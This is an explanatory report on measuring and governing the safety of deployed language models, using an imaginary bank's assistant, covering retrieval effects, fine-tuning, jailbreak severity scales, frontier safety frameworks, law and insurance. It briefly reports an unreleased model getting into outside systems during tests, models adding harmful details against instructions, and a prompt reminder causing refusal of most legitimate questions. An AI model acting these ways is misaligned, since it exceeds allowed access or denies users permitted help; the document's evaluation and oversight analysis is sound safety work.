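### What changes when the model reads documents

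Most business assistants answer from the organisation's own documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and puts them in the prompt. This usually makes answers more accurate, but it can also change how safely a model behaves. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a study from Bloomberg, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models with and without five passages from Wikipedia. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with the passages, most of them less safely. These four show how much the effect varied:

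| Model | Unsafe without documents | Unsafe with safe documents | Unsafe with unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |

Without documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 were equally safe. With documents, Llama 3's overall rate of unsafe responses rose to 9.2%, about nine times Claude's. Only 5.3% of the sets of passages contained any harmful answer, so unsafe documents were not the main cause. Llama 3 sometimes used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as drawing on a passage about police GPS trackers to give advice on escaping pursuit. At other times it added dangerous details that were not in the documents, despite an instruction to use only the documents.

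Gemma's low rate of unsafe responses with documents is misleading, because a weak model can look safe in this setting when it just can't do the task. In a separate test, Gemma also refused 22% of harmless questions, apparently because it was poor at finding answers in the passages.

A newer study separates the possible causes. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, put 346 harmful questions to five small open-weight models. They chose the documents themselves, so the quality of a search engine couldn't affect the results. The table gives the share of questions to which each model gave the correct harmful answer:

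| Model | No documents | Documents containing the answer | Documents on the same topic without it | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4 | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

These are accuracy rates. Safety judges marked a smaller share of replies as unsafe, but the pattern was similar. Documents that contained the answer made every model less safe, while unrelated documents made every model safer, so the longer prompt can't be what made the models less safe. Documents on the same topic without the answer clearly raised the judged unsafe rate only for Qwen. This partly contradicts the Bloomberg study, where safe documents made most models less safe. The two studies used different models, and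 some of Bloomberg's "safe" passages may have contained useful fragments that its judges missed.

They also differ on whether a model's ordinary safety score is a good guide to its safety with documents. An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them, which supports O'Keefe's view that the model matters. In the newer study, Phi-4 was the safest both with and without documents, by the judges' verdicts. But Qwen went from third safest without documents to least safe with the answer supplied. The bank can therefore use a general score to draw up a shortlist, but not to make the final choice.

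The bank should run its tests with the documents that its assistant will search. It should also check that these documents contain nothing customers shouldn't see. If an internal fraud manual explains which payments escape checks, a fraudster could get that information by asking the assistant. Removing the manual is more reliable than expecting the model to withhold its contents.

The bank also needs a judge model that detects the kinds of failure relevant to banking. Of the three judge models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared, Google's ShieldGemma flagged only 0.2% of replies about fraud and scams, while the other two flagged 14.8% and 16.2%. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, so a bank that relied on it would detect almost no unsafe replies about fraud.

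### What fine-tuning can remove

Some organisations fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, perhaps to teach it their products or tone. This can weaken refusals because it changes the parameters that the developer adjusted to produce them. An extreme case in the Bloomberg study is Zephyr, a version of the Mistral model that its makers fine-tuned without keeping its safety training. Without documents, Zephyr responded unsafely to 38.5% of the harmful questions, compared with 8.7% and 20.5% for two of Mistral's own versions.

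On harmless questions that the models had to answer from documents, Zephyr scored almost as well as the two Mistral versions (63.6% against 65.4% and 66.3%). A company that checked only whether its fine-tuned model still answered well could therefore miss a large loss of safety.

A bank that fine-tunes a model on ordinary customer conversations can measure how much safety it loses by running the same safety tests before and after. The comparison does not show how large that loss would be, because Zephyr's makers did not try to preserve refusals and the models differ in other ways. If the bank only wants the assistant to know current fees, it can supply them in documents instead. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged and makes the fees easier to update, but it brings the risks described above.

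### Testing the whole system and setting limits

Pilot messages are the best starting point for the bank's own tests because they show how customers write. But a pilot of 4,000 messages with 20 harmful ones would contain very few severe cases, and friendly pilot users may not include any fraudsters. Staff therefore need to write variations on the messages they have, and people who know how fraud works need to attack the assistant over several turns. The bank should exclude these attacks from its estimate of h because they would inflate it.

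Each test should run on the complete system, with the final instructions, documents, filter and settings. Results for models tested on their own, such as those of Conley and Chang, are useful for choosing candidates but not for approving a product. The bank should record replies before and after filtering, so that it can tell whether to address a failure by changing the model or improving the filter.

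The bank then sets a limit for each class of severity. Suppose its 10,000 harmful messages a month, and the failures of the two models, divide as follows:

| Class | Harmful messages | Failures without filter, A and B | Failures with filter, A and B | Monthly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 500 | 10 and 5 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Moderate | 2,500 | 20 and 75 | 2 and 7.5 | 10 |
| Minor | 7,000 | 70 and 320 | 7 and 32 | 50 |

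Both models meet the limits only with the filter. The bank can then choose B because it refuses 53,730 fewer harmless messages a month than A. B fails four times as often as A overall but half as often in the severe class, a difference that would not be visible in a single unsafe response rate. By the rule of three, verifying the severe limit of one failure in 500 messages takes about 1,500 independent trials without a failure.

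### Retesting after every change

The results apply only to the system the bank tested, and small changes can have large effects. Lei and colleagues tried adding a reminder after each user's message, telling the model to focus on its system prompt. With the reminder, Llama 3.3 refused 85% of disguised off-topic questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. But the same reminder cut acceptance of legitimate questions from 74% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B, and from 67% to 19% for Mistral on Hindi questions. A bank that adopted the reminder because it worked for one model in English could cause another model to refuse most legitimate questions.

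The effect of turning reasoning on is just as unpredictable. Conley and Chang found Grok 4.1 Fast much harder to attack with reasoning on. *OffTopicEval* gives each model a combined score for accepting in-role questions and refusing others, where higher is better. Turning reasoning on raised the score of one Qwen 3 model (30 billion parameters) from 65.1 to 88.6, but lowered that of another (32 billion) from 71.6 to 34.2.

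The bank should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, instructions, documents, filter, tools or settings, and whenever it opens the assistant to new users. If the provider offers fixed versions of a model, the bank can use one so that the model doesn't change between tests. It can run a small set of the most severe cases after every edit and the full set before each release.

The bank also has to decide how much worse a result can get before it blocks a release. Conley and Chang suggest a threshold of three percentage points for the attack techniques and types of content where models fail most. They based this on the margin of error in their own tests, and it may be reasonable for common, minor failures. It is far too loose for the bank's severe class. The rate with model B and the filter could rise from 0.1% to 3%, or from one failure every two months to 15 a month, without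 crossing the threshold.

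## How much remaining risk is accepted, and who answers for it

The imaginary bank tolerated 50 minor failures a month but only one severe failure, and it chose those limits itself. Any organisation that deploys a general-purpose model has to decide how much residual risk it will accept, meaning the risk left after all safeguards. Many of the people who could be harmed have no say in that decision.

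### Why the same rate can be trivial or intolerable

An unsafe response rate gives every failure the same weight. Expected harm takes severity into account:

expected harm = n × f × s × L.

Here n is the number of harmful prompts of one kind, f is the unsafe response rate on them, s is the chance that an unsafe response leads to real harm, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of prompts of two kinds. All the figures are invented:

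| | Rude replies | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts a year | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Unsafe responses at 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Chance that a response leads to harm | 1 | one in a million |
| Size of the harm | $10 | $1 trillion |
| Expected harm a year | $100,000 | $10 million |

The weapon responses are a thousand times rarer than the rude replies but cause a hundred times more expected harm. The harm from an epidemic is also irreversible, unlike that from a rude reply, for which the company can apologise.

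The weak point of the calculation is s. If one weapon response in 10,000 led to an attack, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year. If one in a billion did, it would be $10,000 a year, less than the harm from rudeness. There is no record of past attacks from which to estimate s. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats such an event as still to come, but notes that developers and government AI institutes now consider one a credible concern.

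### Expected harm or a fixed ceiling

An organisation can add up the expected harm from all kinds of failure and weigh it against the benefits. It can also set a limit on the worst outcomes and keep to it whatever the benefits.

The main argument for using expected harm is that safeguards have drawbacks too. A filter that blocks questions about viruses also blocks some vaccine researchers, and a risk ceiling that ignores this could prevent a lot of useful research for a tiny reduction in risk. Expected harm also shows where the next dollar spent on safety would do the most good.

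One argument for a ceiling is that estimates of s could be wrong by a factor of 100,000, so people can use them to justify almost any decision. The people making the calculation usually want to release the product, and they don't bear most of the loss. A company with $10 billion in assets that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay for at most 1% of it, so if it counts only its own losses, it will greatly underestimate the harm.

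A ceiling on risk still depends on estimates. Suppose a government allows at most one chance in 10,000 per year that a model contributes to a biological attack, and 100 people a year seriously try to misuse the model this way. If one in 1,000 of those who got full help would carry out an attack, the safeguards could fail against at most 0.1% of the people who try, but if only one in 100,000 would, the limit rises to 10%. Testing the 0.1% limit would also be impractical, because by the rule of three it would take about 3,000 independent, skilled attackers who all failed.

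Developers therefore tend to set thresholds for a model's capabilities, which they can test, rather than for the probability of a disaster. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is similarly practical because it is based on whether known attack techniques work. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further and proposes legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, with compulsory government testing before the most advanced models are released. It does not specify which capabilities should be off-limits.

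The bank combined the two approaches. It first required both models to meet its limit on severe failures, then chose the one that refused fewer harmless messages. This seems better wherever a few failures could do irreversible harm, provided that testers can measure what the limit covers.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

An attack success rate counts a jailbreak that produces an insult the same as one that produces a working cyberattack. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, proposed a rating scheme that separates them. The scheme grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). It resembles CVSS, the scale from 0 to 10 that security teams use to rate software flaws.

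Anthropic had published its own draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks in the summer, with four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes skill and effort to turn into an attack | The model does most of the work |
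| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or stays confidential | Already public or very easy to find |

The four scores add up to a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic may then raise the level, for example if it has no quick fix, but may not lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores would have been.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's severity can therefore fall because other tools improve, even if the model and the attack stay the same.

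Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, but an expected-harm calculation depends on the exact multiple. If each step triples the harm, one critical jailbreak is as bad as 27 at level 1, and if each step multiplies it by ten, one is as bad as 1,000. The draft is therefore better for deciding which jailbreak to fix first than for deciding how many minor ones to tolerate.

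Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the draft with CVSS and two later schemes for software flaws. One of these, EPSS, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, because a severe flaw that nobody exploits can matter less than a moderate one that attackers use every day. Anthropic's last two criteria are relevant to that likelihood but do not estimate it.

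A shared scale also doesn't settle who does the grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers contest the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee any action. Developers have an interest in low grades, so the scale would be more credible if somebody else applied it.

### Help from a jailbroken model

Developers have sometimes been reassured that a jailbreak can make a model less accurate, as in the tests by Cunningham and colleagues. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss on a range of Claude models and found that it shrinks as models become more capable. The strongest model kept most of its ability on average, and lost almost none under the most advanced attack. The loss was greater on tasks that required a lot of reasoning than on recall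 of facts.

The tests used multiple-choice questions about biology, which are easier than planning and carrying out a project. Even so, Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks weakening the model when they argue that it is safe. An organisation that estimates s should therefore assume that a successful attacker gets nearly all of the model's ability.

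GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* would make such results easier to compare. Its seven recommendations fall under four principles:

- **Comparability.** Developers report results on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk and with refusals of harmless prompts. They also report how easily attackers can get past the safeguards and how well the model performs once they do.
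- **Deployment.** They assess each major configuration separately.
- **Change over time.** They specify how safeguards will strengthen as the model's help becomes more valuable, and reassess them after new findings.
- **Legitimate science.** They give vetted researchers wider access, with extra oversight to compensate.

GovAI also gives a preliminary sketch of "safeguard levels", which would combine the results into a judgement of whether a deployment can withstand a given type of attacker. Most current evaluations cover the safeguards in and around the model but not access controls and monitoring after release, so a level based on these evaluations could be too low or too high.

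### When a developer may release a dangerous model

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. For biology, most developers use similar tests of whether a model would give people with limited expertise significantly more help than other available resources in obtaining, producing or deploying a biological threat. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards, but its developer can still release it.

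OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risk of severe harm. For a model with "Critical" capability, the same condition also applies during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards are necessary.

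OpenAI had to apply the higher level in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming model Astra. Later that month, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it paused its largest planned training run of that kind and began preparing a new version of the framework. An unreleased model had got into outside systems during internal tests. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so even the highest level allows conditional release.

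Whether a model meets the "sufficiently minimized" standard is a judgement on which careful people could disagree. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* at least makes this judgement a separate step, called the "systemic risk acceptance determination", with risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, relies more on published reasoning. Under the policy, Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the report assesses both the overall risk from Anthropic's models and the marginal risk, meaning what they add to existing risk. The report also gives the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy the models, so outsiders can check those reasons.

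But having to give reasons constrains a company less than having to follow a rule. Anthropic has published safety goals and promised to report whether it meets them, but says they are not hard commitments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that in adopting version 3.0 Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that the new version's basic principle is flexibility. Flexibility has some merit when nobody knows which risks next year's models will bring, but it also lets a company loosen its standards just when keeping them becomes expensive.

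Reviews find that these frameworks have gaps in their criteria and don't always make clear who decides. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that five leading developers have published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on risk management. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors. The scores reflect what companies document, so some may have people in these roles without mentioning them, but a buyer relying on such documents can't tell who could have stopped a release.

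### The weakest model and each company's share

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model, because attackers can switch models. Suppose three equally capable models cost $100, $300 and $14,000 to break. If the maker of the $14,000 model made it ten times as expensive to break, an attacker would still pay $100. If the maker of the $100 model did the same, the attacker would pay $300, because the second model would then be the cheapest to break.

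The argument that other models pose the same risk depends on those models being equally capable. When one model can do something dangerous that no other can, its own safeguards determine the risk until a competitor catches up. The argument is therefore weakest for a developer at the frontier.

The usual reply is that a company answers only for its own contribution. That seems right, but a company can measure its contribution against a fixed baseline, such as a world without AI models, or against whatever models are already available. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* compared existing models with a version of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, that researchers had fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned version performed worse than OpenAI's own o3, which had not reached the High level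 for biological risk.

Comparing a new model with existing ones shows whether its release would change anything for an attacker. But the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) warns that this can lead to "risk creep". If each new model is allowed to add 10% to the existing risk, ten releases can multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, even though each one met the standard. A fixed baseline prevents this, but a careful company may then lose business to a less careful one while attackers get the same help elsewhere.

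Judging a model's risk by comparison with other models can also leave nobody responsible. If two companies' models each give an attacker the same help, either company can truthfully say that the attack would have happened without its model. By that reasoning neither would answer for the attack, although each company can use this defense only because the other failed to secure its model.

Some safety rules already depend on what other developers have released. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A template framework from the evaluation group METR (2025) requires certain protections against the theft of a model only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market. That exception is reasonable, because a thief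 gains little from stealing a model if a better one is free to download. OpenAI's clause is riskier, since it could lead several companies to lower their standards in turn. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises the same worry about several of the developers it reviewed.

Good decisions by one company are fragile protection. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* credits Anthropic with giving selected companies and agencies early access to a powerful hacking model so they could strengthen their defences. It calls this an ad hoc success that depended on one company's choice rather than a lasting system.

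Comparison with other models gives the bank no excuse for leaking its customers' records, because another company's chatbot can't supply them.

### What the law asks

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, to reduce risks until they can judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk acceptable. Providers must also test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against inputs designed to make the model fail. Neither article sets a maximum failure rate, so providers have to choose one and defend it.

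Article 9 and Article 15 bind the provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market. An organisation that only deploys a high-risk system has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions, assigning people to oversee the system and monitoring it. But a deployer can become a provider by selling the system under its own name, or by adapting a general-purpose model to a high-risk use. The bank's assistant for questions about fees would probably not be high-risk. If the bank used the same model to build a system that decides who gets a loan, the bank would probably take on a provider's duties.

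The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date its rules for most high-risk systems would start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and an EU code of practice describes how to meet them. A later version of the METR template draws mainly on that code and partly on SB 53, a California law. The numbers in SB 53 define a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident) but don't limit its probability. METR says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company could follow it closely and still run a risk that METR considers too high.

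In the United States, the best-known general guidance is voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the standards agency NIST, explicitly does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. It asks organisations to decide this and to document the residual risk to customers and users. It also advises them to stop development or deployment safely when a system presents an unacceptable risk, such as a catastrophic one. NIST's generative AI profile (2024) applies the framework to twelve risks, from false statements to help with weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. Neither document sets a maximum unsafe response rate.

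Congress had bills on frontier AI pending in December 2026. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, shows how a legal ceiling might work. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. They would have six months to publish the levels. Given how little anyone knows about s, the agencies would probably find it easier to specify safeguards than a probability. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

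### Contracts, insurance and certificates

A deployer usually has to answer to its own customers first, as Air Canada did for its chatbot. Whether it can then recover the money from the model's developer depends on their contract. Suppliers of software and AI services commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the bank pays $200,000 a year for its model and a leak of customer records costs it $5 million, it could recover at most 4% of the loss under such a limit, even if the model alone caused the leak.

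The contract should also state who runs which safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) notes that some safeguards, such as classifiers and user monitoring, may be the responsibility of the company that builds on a model. Otherwise, the bank and the developer may each assume that the other is watching for fraud, leaving nobody to do it.

Ordinary insurance may not cover the remaining risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Some specialist policies pay only if a system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. Under such a policy, the deployer of a chatbot that gave wrong answers 2% of the time when assessed would bear the cost of that accepted error rate. If the rate rose to 6%, the insurer might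 cover losses from the increase.

Insurance works badly for the worst outcomes, because no insurer could pay for a trillion-dollar epidemic. American law deals with a similar problem for nuclear accidents. It requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and share the cost of losses above that coverage, but it caps their total liability. The public bears much of the risk of losses beyond that cap. A similar scheme for AI would compensate some victims, but the cap would weaken the developer's financial reason to prevent a disaster.

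Certificates mostly cover a company's procedures. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, auditors check whether an organisation has a working system for managing AI, including a process for assessing risks. A certified company could still have a high unsafe response rate if it had assessed and accepted that rate. AILuminate's top grade includes a numerical limit, but the grade is voluntary and doesn't cover the bank's own rules.

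The bank could use its contract to require the developer to give notice before changing the model, share logs after an incident and let the bank leave without penalty if the severe failure rate exceeds an agreed figure. A large bank may have the bargaining power to get these terms. A small company will usually have to accept the developer's standard contract, so it has more reason to limit what the assistant can see and do.
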